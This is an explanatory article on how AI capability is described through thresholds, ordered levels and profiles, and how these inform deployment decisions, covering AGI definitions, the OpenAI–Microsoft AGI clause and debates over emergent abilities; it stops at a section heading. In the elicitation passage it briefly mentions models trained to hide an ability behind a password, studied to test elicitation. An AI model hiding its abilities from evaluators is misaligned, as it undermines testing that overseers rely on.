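# Graded Scales and Thresholds in Describing AI Capability and Deciding When to Deploy

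## What capability levels, thresholds and readiness criteria are

A capability level is a description of how much an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a stated action falls due, such as adding protections against misuse. A readiness criterion is a condition that a system has to meet before an organisation puts it to a particular use. People who build, buy or regulate AI need all of these because of an awkward mismatch. Ability mostly changes by degrees, from one version of a system to the next, but at some point somebody has to release the system, restrict it or withhold it. (Some abilities do turn up suddenly and surprise the developers, though even these come in better and worse versions.)

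Koessler and colleagues (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, trace much of the danger from the most advanced systems to a small number of "go/no-go" decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or deploy a finished model. A company can also limit a release by opening the model to a small group of users first, or by keeping it on the company's own servers and offering access only through an online service. Each of these options still requires a yes-or-no decision on a particular date, with whatever evidence is available.

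### Capability, risk, safeguards and readiness

Arguments about whether a model is "too powerful to release" tend to run four things together.

Capability is what a system can do when someone competent prompts it and gives it suitable tools, whether or not anyone has deployed it for that purpose. A capability can exist long before it has much effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked. It distinguishes when an ability first appears, probably inside the company that built the system, from when it reaches widely used products and when it measurably affects society. American factories, for example, saw productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after they first adopted it. Software can spread far faster, but each stage is still a separate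 thing to predict and act on.

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Capability affects risk, since a model that helps chemists find medicines might also help a terrorist find toxins. But Koessler and colleagues treat capability as only an imperfect proxy for risk. Harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled and determined they are, and how well society has prepared.

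A safeguard, such as a filter on a model's answers or a check on who the customers are, lowers the chance or extent of harm without necessarily removing the capability behind it. Suppose a company offers a model through its website with such filters, then also publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. The capability is the same in both cases, but the downloadable copy carries more risk because users can strip its safeguards more easily and the company can never recall it.

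Readiness is a judgment about a system and its safeguards in one particular use. Calling a system ready always means accepting some risk. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a company that deploys a model might accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the model's help.

Developers can decide to release a model without settling whether it has a dangerous capability. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and released them with additional safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

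A high level of capability does not settle readiness, and neither does a low one. Take a hospital that is thinking of letting a leading general-purpose model set drug doses with no pharmacist checking them. Such models pass professional licensing exams in medicine. They also still fabricated information at times as of early 2026, and Bengio and colleagues judged that the known techniques could not bring failure rates down to the level that many high-stakes settings require. On that evidence the model is highly capable and unready for this job. (Put the pharmacist back, checking every dose, and the answer might change, although the model has not.)

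A chess engine such as AlphaZero is a far weaker system overall. CeSIA's *Intelligence*, a chapter of a textbook from a French AI safety centre, rates it as better than all humans, but on only roughly 0.01% of cognitive tasks, an illustrative figure that nobody has measured. DeepMind never released AlphaZero to the public, but comparable engines such as Stockfish are free to download. Because the worst likely outcome is a lost game, a chess club could install one immediately for its members to practise against.

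### How people find out what a model can do

Nobody reads capability directly off a model. People infer it from tests, and three terms come up constantly.

An evaluation is any systematic assessment of a system's performance, weaknesses or likely effects, before or after deployment. The narrower term "benchmark" means a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring, so that different models answer the same questions. Software now does much of the scoring, often with a second language model grading the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers these automated evaluations and describes them as one subset of a broad field. Other evaluations need people. In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its weak points. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the AI and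 without it, for example with only an internet search. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, says that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most that a model can do in a test. A model that fails a task when prompted carelessly may succeed with a better prompt, a web browser or further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that tests for dangerous abilities have to reach the upper limit of what a model can do, or the institute and bodies like it will underestimate the danger. *The Elicitation Game*, which tests elicitation techniques on models trained to hide an ability behind a password, mentions numerous cases in which people drew hidden abilities out of ordinary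 models, sometimes long after release.

A poor score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. A good score can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results before deployment often seem to overstate how useful a system will be, because tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. So the same tests can lead a developer to underestimate what a determined expert could do with a model and overestimate what it will do for an ordinary office.

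### Four ways to describe ability

Given some test results, there are several ways to write them down, and they support different conclusions.

The simplest way to classify AI capability is with a yes-or-no threshold, such as whether a system is "human-level". This sorts systems into two groups, so a rule can apply to only one of them. But it doesn't record differences within each group, so a system that barely passes is classified the same as one that far exceeds the threshold.

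Ordered levels are a ranked series of named steps, each with its own entry condition. A prominent example is the "Levels of AGI" table from Google DeepMind. Levels can be used to rank systems, but not to measure how far apart they are. If people rate their health as poor, reasonable, good or excellent, their answers have an order, but nobody knows whether the step from poor to reasonable is as big as the step from good to excellent. For the same reason, we cannot work out how fast a model improved from the fact that it rose two levels in a year.

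A continuous measure can give distances if its units are equal. In 1946, the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens distinguished interval scales from ratio scales. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences are meaningful but ratios are not, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. On a ratio scale, such as length, both are meaningful. Benchmark percentages often fail to qualify even as an interval scale, although they look like a ratio scale. A rise from 94% to 99% adds the same five points as a rise from 50% to 55%, but the last few questions may be much harder than the middle ones. Once most models score near the top, the benchmark hardly separates them.

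Some measures have better units. The research group METR uses the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, with length measured by how many hours the tasks take a human. Sarma and colleagues report that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was nearly five hours. Five hours is twice as long as two and a half, but a model that scores five hours may not have twice the ability of one that scores two and a half.

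A capability profile is a set of separate scores, one for each ability. Profiles suit current AI because its abilities are uneven, or "jagged". The same system can excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. With a profile, a buyer can compare strengths and pick a model that is good at what they need. But a profile ranks one system above another overall only if it does at least as well on every score. CeSIA contrasts a system that reaches 90% performance on 30% of tasks with one that reaches 60% on 70% of tasks, and suggests that they might need different safety protocols. Somebody has to decide how much breadth counts against depth before either system can be called more capable.

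A company with a continuous measure of capability can divide it into levels and reduce those levels to a yes or no, but it can't recover the original score from the yes or no. Graded scales and thresholds are compatible, so a company can measure capability in fine degrees and still use a threshold to decide when to act. It also needs a reason for setting the threshold at a particular point.

### Vague words

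Ordinary language is not much help in finding that place. *Vagueness* (Égré, 2026) gives the example of "tall", which has clear cases on both sides and borderline cases, such as a man of 180 cm, where competent speakers disagree and no answer is simply correct. "Tall" can be read as "of a height greater than *t*", where the language never fixes *t*, whereas "taller than 173 cm" sets *t* at 173 cm.

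Vague terms cause problems for reasoning in small steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives a version of the ancient sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap. A one-day-old human is a child. A human who is a child on one day is still a child the next. Applying the second statement repeatedly leads to the conclusion that a person 36,500 days old, about a hundred years, is a child. That is absurd, so the second statement must be false somewhere, but denying it seems to commit one to a particular day on which childhood ends.

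The same puzzle arises for "generally intelligent". A developer could save a copy of a model after every hour of training, from a first copy that produces gibberish to a last one that passes law exams. For nearly every pair of consecutive copies, nobody could defend calling one generally intelligent and the other not.

Vagueness is a bigger problem for AI than for height. A sorites series needs values in order along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* explains. For "tall", that dimension is height. Intelligence has no agreed dimension, and hours of training are only a stand-in for one. Égré gives "intelligent" as an example of a word that leaves open which qualities matter and how to combine them, as well as how much is enough. The literature on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed name for AI that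 matches humans across most cognitive work, shows similar disagreement. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in use and conclude that AGI is a family of related concepts without one well-defined threshold.

Further inquiry can settle some unclear cases but not others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mother cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can calculate his body mass index, and if that is inconclusive, she can consult a weight-for-height chart. As long as some better method remains, the case is borderline only relative to the methods used so far. If no possible method would settle it, the case is unclear because the word itself is vague. The two situations call for different responses when assessing AI. A better experiment could, in large part, answer whether a given model helps novices make a pathogen. Whether the model is "really"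 generally intelligent may be a question that no experiment can answer, in which case more testing would not help. It is also a mistake to dismiss a question as hopelessly vague too early.

Vagueness also doesn't justify assuming the best. On the same account, an operator who admits that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" admits to not knowing that it is seaworthy. The operator therefore should not claim that the ferry is safe to sail.

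### Lines that people find and lines that people choose

People can set a sharp boundary for a vague word when they have a use for one. A law can treat everyone under eighteen as a child without implying that anything in a person changes on that birthday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that such a boundary should be judged by its simplicity, how much of ordinary usage it preserves and how fruitful it is, not by whether it is true. A few philosophers maintain that vague words have hidden sharp boundaries that nobody can know. Even if they are right, those boundaries can't help anyone make a decision.

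Other thresholds exist whether or not anyone sets them. For example, water at a given pressure boiled at the same temperature before there were thermometers. AI may have thresholds of this sort. Sarma and colleagues describe systems able to automate nearly all AI research and so speed up the development of their successors. If this feedback loop starts at a definite level of ability, that level is such a threshold, but if the loop speeds up gradually, anyone who wants a threshold will have to choose one.

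Most thresholds in safety regulation are chosen by regulators and don't mark a physical change in the thing being regulated. Koessler and colleagues collect several examples. US aviation rules require failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator calls a risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above one in ten thousand per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million, leaving the wide range in between to judgement. In AI, the European Union attaches extra duties to models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, while a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>.

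People choose where to draw a threshold, but they can choose badly, because the facts determine what happens on either side of it. Égré similarly points out that when software classifies images by probability, where to put the cutoff depends partly on the good and bad consequences of the resulting decisions. Capability thresholds are further complicated because people set them on ability in order to control risk. As of 2024, Koessler and colleagues found it unclear whether AI companies' capability thresholds kept risk to an acceptable level.

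### Five positions

People who accept everything above can still disagree about which description should guide deployment. Five positions cover most of the debate:

- One general threshold: the arrival of AGI, on some stated definition, is the event that matters most, and plans should turn on it.
- Ordered levels: progress runs through several recognisable stages, and expectations and precautions should rise with each.
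- Capability profiles: abilities vary too independently for any overall grade, so people should measure each one separately and, where possible, on a continuous scale.
- Thresholds tied to specific dangers: what should trigger action is a particular harmful ability, such as help with biological weapons, as in the safety policies of several leading AI companies.
- Overall judgement argued from evidence: no score should decide by itself, and a developer should have to make a reasoned case that this system is acceptably safe in this setting.

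## The case for a single threshold of general intelligence

People who favour a single threshold usually call it AGI, a term that spread in the 2000s to distinguish one kind of AI research from the rest. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, recalls choosing "Artificial General Intelligence" as the title of a 2005 book of research papers, after discussions with contributors such as Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind. The group later learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in an article about AI and nanotechnology. The founders of AI in the 1950s and 1960s had mostly hoped to build something like human general intelligence, but engineers instead put into practical use "narrow" AI, which handles a specific set of tasks and usually needs a person to reprogram it when the task or setting changes slightly.

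### A difference in kind

Goertzel's "core AGI hypothesis" (2014) holds that creating and studying systems with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating and studying narrower ones. If this is right, there is a real boundary between narrow and general AI, and a developer will not cross it by adding tasks to a narrow system, however many they add.

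Large language models are hard to classify because they do so many things. Goertzel argued that mid-2023 models such as GPT-4 were still narrow, though they covered more ground than any one person's mind. Their scope was roughly the tasks that people had already demonstrated on the internet. Humans keep adding to that set, and a century ago nobody knew how to do much of what it now contains. This suggests testing for generality by checking whether a system can do things that its training material gives no example of. Goertzel's verdict covered only 2023 models, so later ones would have to be tested again.

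The hypothesis supports a single threshold less than it seems to. It concerns how researchers build and study a system, and a new design need not bring a sudden gain in ability. The first jet aircraft, which flew in 1939, was a new kind of machine, but it was slower than the fastest propeller aircraft of that year. Goertzel also accepts that real systems have varying degrees of generality, and that AI researchers are far from agreeing on whether the boundary is continuous.

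Goertzel prefers the term "human-capable" to "human-level" for a system at least as good as people on every major dimension of human intelligence. Computers passed people at arithmetic long ago, so a system that caught up on everything would by then be far better than people at much of it. It would cross the threshold only when its last lagging ability reached human level, so a system could transform most office work and still fall short because of one persistent weakness.

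Goertzel is not troubled by the lack of an agreed definition of AGI, because biologists have no crisp definition of "life" either and still study viruses and build organisms that are only partly lifelike. This is a fair defence of AGI as a research topic. It works less well for a threshold, because someone who has promised to do something when AGI arrives has to decide whether it has arrived, while a biologist can study a virus without deciding whether it is alive.

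### What one line is good for

People might want to agree on a threshold for general intelligence even if no natural boundary exists. Companies, forecasters and governments that use the same threshold can compare their expectations and make promises to each other, and a treaty could attach duties to it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a definition meant for coordination can be quite vague and still work, since its purpose is to help different parties converge on a shared vocabulary.

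Forecasting shows the benefit of a single threshold fairly clearly. Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because the definition has not changed, readers can compare the answers over time. For instance, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that views on the chance of an "intelligence explosion" had stayed fairly stable across the surveys.

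Another argument is that some effects might appear only near the top of the scale. The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes it in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre concedes that AI's abilities are uneven, and that people differ too much at any one kind of mental work for there to be a "human level". But Aguirre still thinks we need names for certain levels, "even if they are reductive", because those levels correspond to crucial thresholds in AI's effects on society.

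Aguirre likens using current general-purpose systems to having a smart but limited temp who makes the user more productive. Full AGI, by contrast, is defined by Aguirre as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and also learns new skills. It could do any job that people do mainly by computer or phone, without help or oversight.

Suppose an insurance claims handler's job consists of ten tasks. An AI that does nine of them makes the handler faster, and the employer may need fewer handlers, but someone still has to do the tenth. Once the AI can do the tenth task, the employer no longer needs a handler. The gain in ability from nine tasks to ten may be the same size as the gain from eight to nine, but the consequence for the handler is quite different.

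That reasoning has a gap because the last task differs from one job to the next. For the claims handler it may be calming an angry customer, and for an accountant it may be noticing that a client is lying. Employers would then automate jobs at different times, spread over years. They would automate them all at once only if the last obstacle in nearly every job were the same missing ability, such as learning on the job or working for weeks without supervision.

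### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft, two of the largest companies in AI, tied commercial rights to a single threshold, artificial general intelligence (AGI). Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the public wording to July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI announced it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter, published the year before, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under the early terms, OpenAI's board would decide whether AGI had been reached, and Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's technology as soon as OpenAI declared AGI, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

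The charter's definition is hard to apply in a dispute over money. Nobody has a list of economically valuable work, or a rule for how much human supervision a system may have while it "outperforms" anyone. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a firmer definition in 2023, under which AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Accountants can at least assess a claim about profits. But profits depend on prices and competitors as well as on what the system can do, so a very capable system in a crowded market might never qualify.

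In October 2025 the companies changed who decides. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but that an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. Quite a lot still hung on the answer:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive right of its Azure cloud service to offer OpenAI's models to developers, lasted until AGI.
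- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- The companies' revenue-sharing agreement lasted until the panel verified AGI.

Microsoft also protected itself against an early declaration of AGI. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI.

OpenAI and Microsoft jointly affirmed in February 2026 that these terms still stood, but replaced them two months later. Under the agreement OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are capped and continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue.

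Willison concludes from that wording that the AGI clause is dead. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, arguing that the published terms make the trigger matter less commercially, but that the companies have not disclosed whether the panel keeps any role or why they made the change. The April announcement does not mention AGI or the panel, and it leaves open what happened to the separate rights over research methods. The public record does show that the companies moved the main payments and licences from a threshold to dates, such as the end of 2030, which anyone can tell have passed.

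A defender of the single threshold could reply that the clause was an unusually hard test, because OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to deny it. Safety researchers watching for the same event would have no such conflict. But a company deciding whether to deploy a profitable model, or a regulator deciding whether to stop it, is in a position much more like the two companies' than the researchers'.

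### Does ability jump?

If general intelligence is different in kind, we might expect abilities to arrive suddenly as developers approach it. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reviews the evidence at length to support its "approximate continuity assumption". Under this assumption, general capabilities improve fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as developers put in more computation, data and research effort.

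Part of their case is historical. Grace and colleagues searched for technologies in which a measure that people were trying to improve suddenly leapt ahead. They found several leaps worth more than a century of progress at the previous rate, but few given how extensively they searched. Such leaps are plausibly rare because when thousands of people work on a problem, they divide it into parts. If the parts depend on each other, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the parts can substitute for each other, a breakthrough in one contributes only a fraction of the total.

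The rest of the evidence comes from studies of AI models. One study that the DeepMind researchers cite predicted average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computation. Another found that a single underlying factor, something like general competence, rose smoothly as computation increased a hundred-thousandfold. A third extrapolated scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computation and was off by as much as 20 points, a large error if a decision depends on the score.

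DeepMind has a stake in the conclusion because its safety plan relies on testing each generation of models and adjusting before the next, which works only if the next generation is not wildly different. The researchers are open about this and say what would undermine the assumption, such as a new paradigm in how AI works.

#### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Progress on individual tasks has looked much less smooth than average progress across tasks. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if small models lacked it and large models had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. For a while, their paper was the best-known evidence that AI ability comes in jumps.

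In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps mostly came from the scoring. Most of the reported cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, used either multiple choice or exact match, where an answer earns nothing unless it is entirely correct. When the researchers gave partial credit, for example by counting the edits needed to correct an answer, the curves became smoother and easier to predict. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues showed that Wei's cases could be predicted accurately. Those cases had looked abrupt partly because they relied on a few models spread over a huge range of sizes, which makes almost any curve seem to jump.

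A theorem in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) concerns an underlying measure *s*(*n*) that never falls and approaches 1 as *n* grows, and a test that records 0 while *s*(*n*) is below some cutoff *τ* and 1 once it is above. The recorded score jumps from 0 to 1 at the cutoff, however small the steps in *s*(*n*) are, so a jump in a pass-or-fail score is not evidence of a jump in the underlying measure.

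DeepMind's reviewers found only a few cases in which a model went from chance accuracy to more than 90%. GPT-3 did so on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 on a test called Hindsight Neglect. Both improvements followed a roughly tenfold increase in training computation, an increase that is rare between one model and the next.

The same reviewers acknowledge that the measurement argument has limits. People often care about the all-or-nothing score. A bank that asks for a working payment program, for example, gets no benefit from one that is nearly correct. Researchers also tend to find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump and know where to look, so it is not much help in predicting the next one.

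#### Long tasks

Smooth progress on individual steps can produce abrupt progress on whole tasks. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of completing the task correctly is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Success at each step | Success on a 20-step task | Success on a 200-step task |
|---|---|---|
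| 80% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 12% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 36% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |

When a system's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 99%, its developer sees a nine-point improvement, but a customer with a 20-step task sees it go from nearly always failing to usually working. This is probably the best argument for expecting sudden effects from gradual progress, and it fits Aguirre's point about whole jobs, since most jobs involve many steps that depend on one another.

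The way errors compound over many steps is a poor argument for a single threshold. A system needs about 96.6% reliability per step to finish a 20-step task half the time, and about 99.65% to do the same with 200 steps. Success rates rise steeply at a different level of reliability for each task length, so users with tasks of different lengths will see sudden progress at different times. Real systems also check their work. If a system catches and repairs half of its mistakes, a 90% success rate per step becomes 95%, and success on the 20-step task rises from 12% to 36% with no improvement in the first attempt at each step.

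DeepMind's researchers consider threshold effects the most compelling argument against their own view. A model that reaches some level of coherence in its reasoning might gain many abilities at once. Their example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The technique helps only models above a certain size, but its results improve smoothly as models grow, and that size is where they overtake the results of ordinary prompting. The researchers expect such crossovers to have little impact, mostly because large jumps are rare in other fields that also have threshold effects.

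#### A feedback loop

Even if the continuity assumption holds, AI capability could change suddenly in calendar time. The assumption concerns progress for a given amount of computation, data and research, and AI could make the research itself much faster. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that very little time would pass between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones.

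DeepMind's researchers use a standard growth model to show when this could happen. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, the amount of research is proportional to *A*, and the model becomes:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* *A*<sup>1 + *λ* − *β*</sup>

Here *k* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If *λ*/*β* is greater than 1, each improvement speeds up research more than it makes new ideas harder to find, and growth in the model accelerates without limit. If the ratio is below 1, progress continues but its percentage growth rate falls.

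That is a real threshold, with a different outcome on each side. Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated the ratio at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. For several other kinds of software the middle estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model leaves out the experiments that research needs, which makes it too optimistic, and holds hardware fixed, which makes it too pessimistic.

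The ratio poses a difficulty for the single-threshold view because it describes the research field and doesn't measure how general any system is. The model requires AI that can do all AI research, but a system might do that and still be very bad at running a restaurant or comforting a patient. Someone worried about the feedback loop would do better to watch for the automation of AI research than for AGI.

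### Objections to AGI as the line

When AGI arrives depends heavily on who defines it. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys that give an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, even though machines that beat workers at every task should be able to do every job. The estimates are old by the field's standards, but the gap still matters because the experts were looking at the same technology. A government that planned around "AGI" would have to choose between the two dates.

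Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that settling on a definition of AGI involves more than technical convenience. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like health. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to approve of it, so anyone who defines AGI has to decide which abilities are worth having.

Some of those decisions are easy to spot. OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work, which gives less weight to caring for one's own elderly parent, for example, than to doing the same thing for wages. Other definitions leave out physical tasks, whereas a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. A language model could meet a definition that leaves out physical tasks and still fail the coffee test. Researchers also disagree about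 whether a machine must think like a human or only produce the right results.

A threshold can embody value judgements and still be useful, as a voting age is in elections. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to people presenting these judgements as technical findings, because that keeps everyone else out of the argument, but they do not treat the judgements themselves as mistakes.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues against AGI as a research goal. It identifies six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse, including an illusion of consensus, in which people use one word for different aims, and a "goal lottery", in which money or luck decides what researchers pursue. Another is "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. This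 matters directly for deployment because engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, and a system that its makers advertise as able to do anything has no such conditions.

They propose pursuing many specific goals instead, with more kinds of people helping to set them. They admit they cannot rule out that better definitions of AGI could avoid the traps, but they doubt this would go far enough, because people would keep their hopes and fears about the word however carefully it was defined. They also allow that a strong consensus on one goal can be crucial for collective action, as with climate change. They object to AGI as a goal, so someone could accept their whole argument and still want to know when AGI had arrived.

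A different objection is that little may change on the day a system crosses the threshold. As with electricity in factories, the effects may lag well behind the ability, because a system that can do a job still has to get past procurement, regulation and customers who prefer a person. Economists disagree widely about how much these obstacles will hold AI back. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast that AI would add no more than 0.9% to US output over ten years. Even in Tom Davidson's model of a fast transition, which it also cites, AI takes about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of mental work to being able to automate nearly all of it. The AI researchers in Grace's surveys gave a median chance of only 20% to explosive growth two years after high-level machine intelligence.

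People who favour the threshold can answer that a system able to do any job could also do the work of installing itself, and that waiting for visible effects would leave too little time to prepare. Both points are reasonable, but they are arguments for acting before AGI, and so for having an earlier threshold as well.

### Can anyone settle a claim that AGI has arrived?

Aguilera Briones tries to make such claims decidable, or at least to show why they are not. The proposed framework, DAF-AGI, does not define AGI. It takes other people's definitions and rates each one low, partial or high on five questions:

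- Does it give a test whose result competent people would agree on?
- Does it require breadth, either across areas fixed in advance or through success in unfamiliar conditions?
- Does it make clear whether the system must act autonomously?
- Does it specify the standard, such as which humans the system has to match?
- Will the rule mean the same thing later, with a record of any changes?

A separate, unscored audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who can change the rule. Aguilera Briones does not add the ratings together, because a single total would hide the differences the framework is meant to show.

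| What counts as AGI | Agreed test | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating humans at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Doing most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| A place on a scale of depth and breadth (DeepMind's "Levels of AGI") | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
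| Matching a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently (François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The definition closest to everyday speech, "better than humans at most cognitive tasks", does worst because the person making the claim can choose the tasks and the humans, even after seeing the results. No definition rates highly for stability, so anyone who writes one into a law or contract will probably have to revise it later.

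Aguilera Briones then tests the common claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the first definition in the table can support the claim, if everyone accepts the choice of tasks. The definition in OpenAI's charter cannot settle it without evidence about how much labour AI can replace. The other three definitions do not support it. The most revealing disagreement is over how to compare a system with a well-educated adult. Someone comparing results task by task can conclude that current systems meet the standard, while someone who requires a match across the whole range of abilities finds severe weaknesses, such as in storing long-term memories. Newer systems might well get different verdicts, but the disagreement over how to make the comparison would remain.

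More test results cannot settle the claim by themselves. People first have to decide on the definition, the comparison group, the tasks, and who certifies the result. After that, the evidence may give a clear answer.

The framework itself has had little testing. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, rated them and wrote the claim, and acknowledges that nobody knows whether independent raters would agree. The ratings also depend on what a definition is for, which here is reaching a public verdict. Aguilera Briones notes that false alarms can be reasonable in a definition meant to trigger protective action early, but not in one meant to announce that AGI has arrived. A government that wants safeguards in place in time should therefore set a lower threshold than two companies deciding when a payment stops, even if all of them call their threshold AGI.

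## The case for ordered levels

Ordered levels give each threshold its own name, so people who need different thresholds don't have to call them all AGI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the best-known set in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023).

They began with nine existing attempts to say what AGI is, including OpenAI's charter and the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. From the strengths and faults of these attempts they drew six principles for a usable definition:

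- Judge a system by what it can do, not by how it works inside. It need not be conscious or think as people do.
- Count both generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, and performance, how well it does them.
- Require mental tasks but not physical ones. The mental tasks should include "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
- Rate a system's potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it.
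- Test with realistic tasks that people value, even if these are harder to score automatically than the usual benchmarks.
- Describe the path to AGI as well as the endpoint.

### The "Levels of AGI" table

Because generality and performance both count, Morris and colleagues arranged their levels as a table, with a row for each level of performance and columns for narrow and general systems. Narrow systems handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

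| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People doing online piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
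| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (this would be "artificial superintelligence") |

The percentiles compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, that means people who are literate and fluent in the language, so a Competent system writes at least as well as half of them. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some.

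The table helps clarify arguments in which people mean different things by AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI. Morris and colleagues place the definition behind that claim at Emerging, because it requires breadth but not much reliability. They place the definition in OpenAI's charter at Virtuoso, three levels up. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived or is far off may therefore agree about what the systems can do. Morris and colleagues think that Competent best fits many older ideas of AGI and that reaching it might bring rapid social change.

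The examples in the table are old. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed chatbots at Emerging, judging them Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, such as mathematics and getting facts right. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) list GPT-4.5 at the same level in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, and Aguilera Briones repeated the Emerging rating in 2026. These later writers were describing the scheme and ran no new tests. The 2023 rating is therefore not an assessment of the much stronger models of late 2026.

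### Keeping capability apart from use

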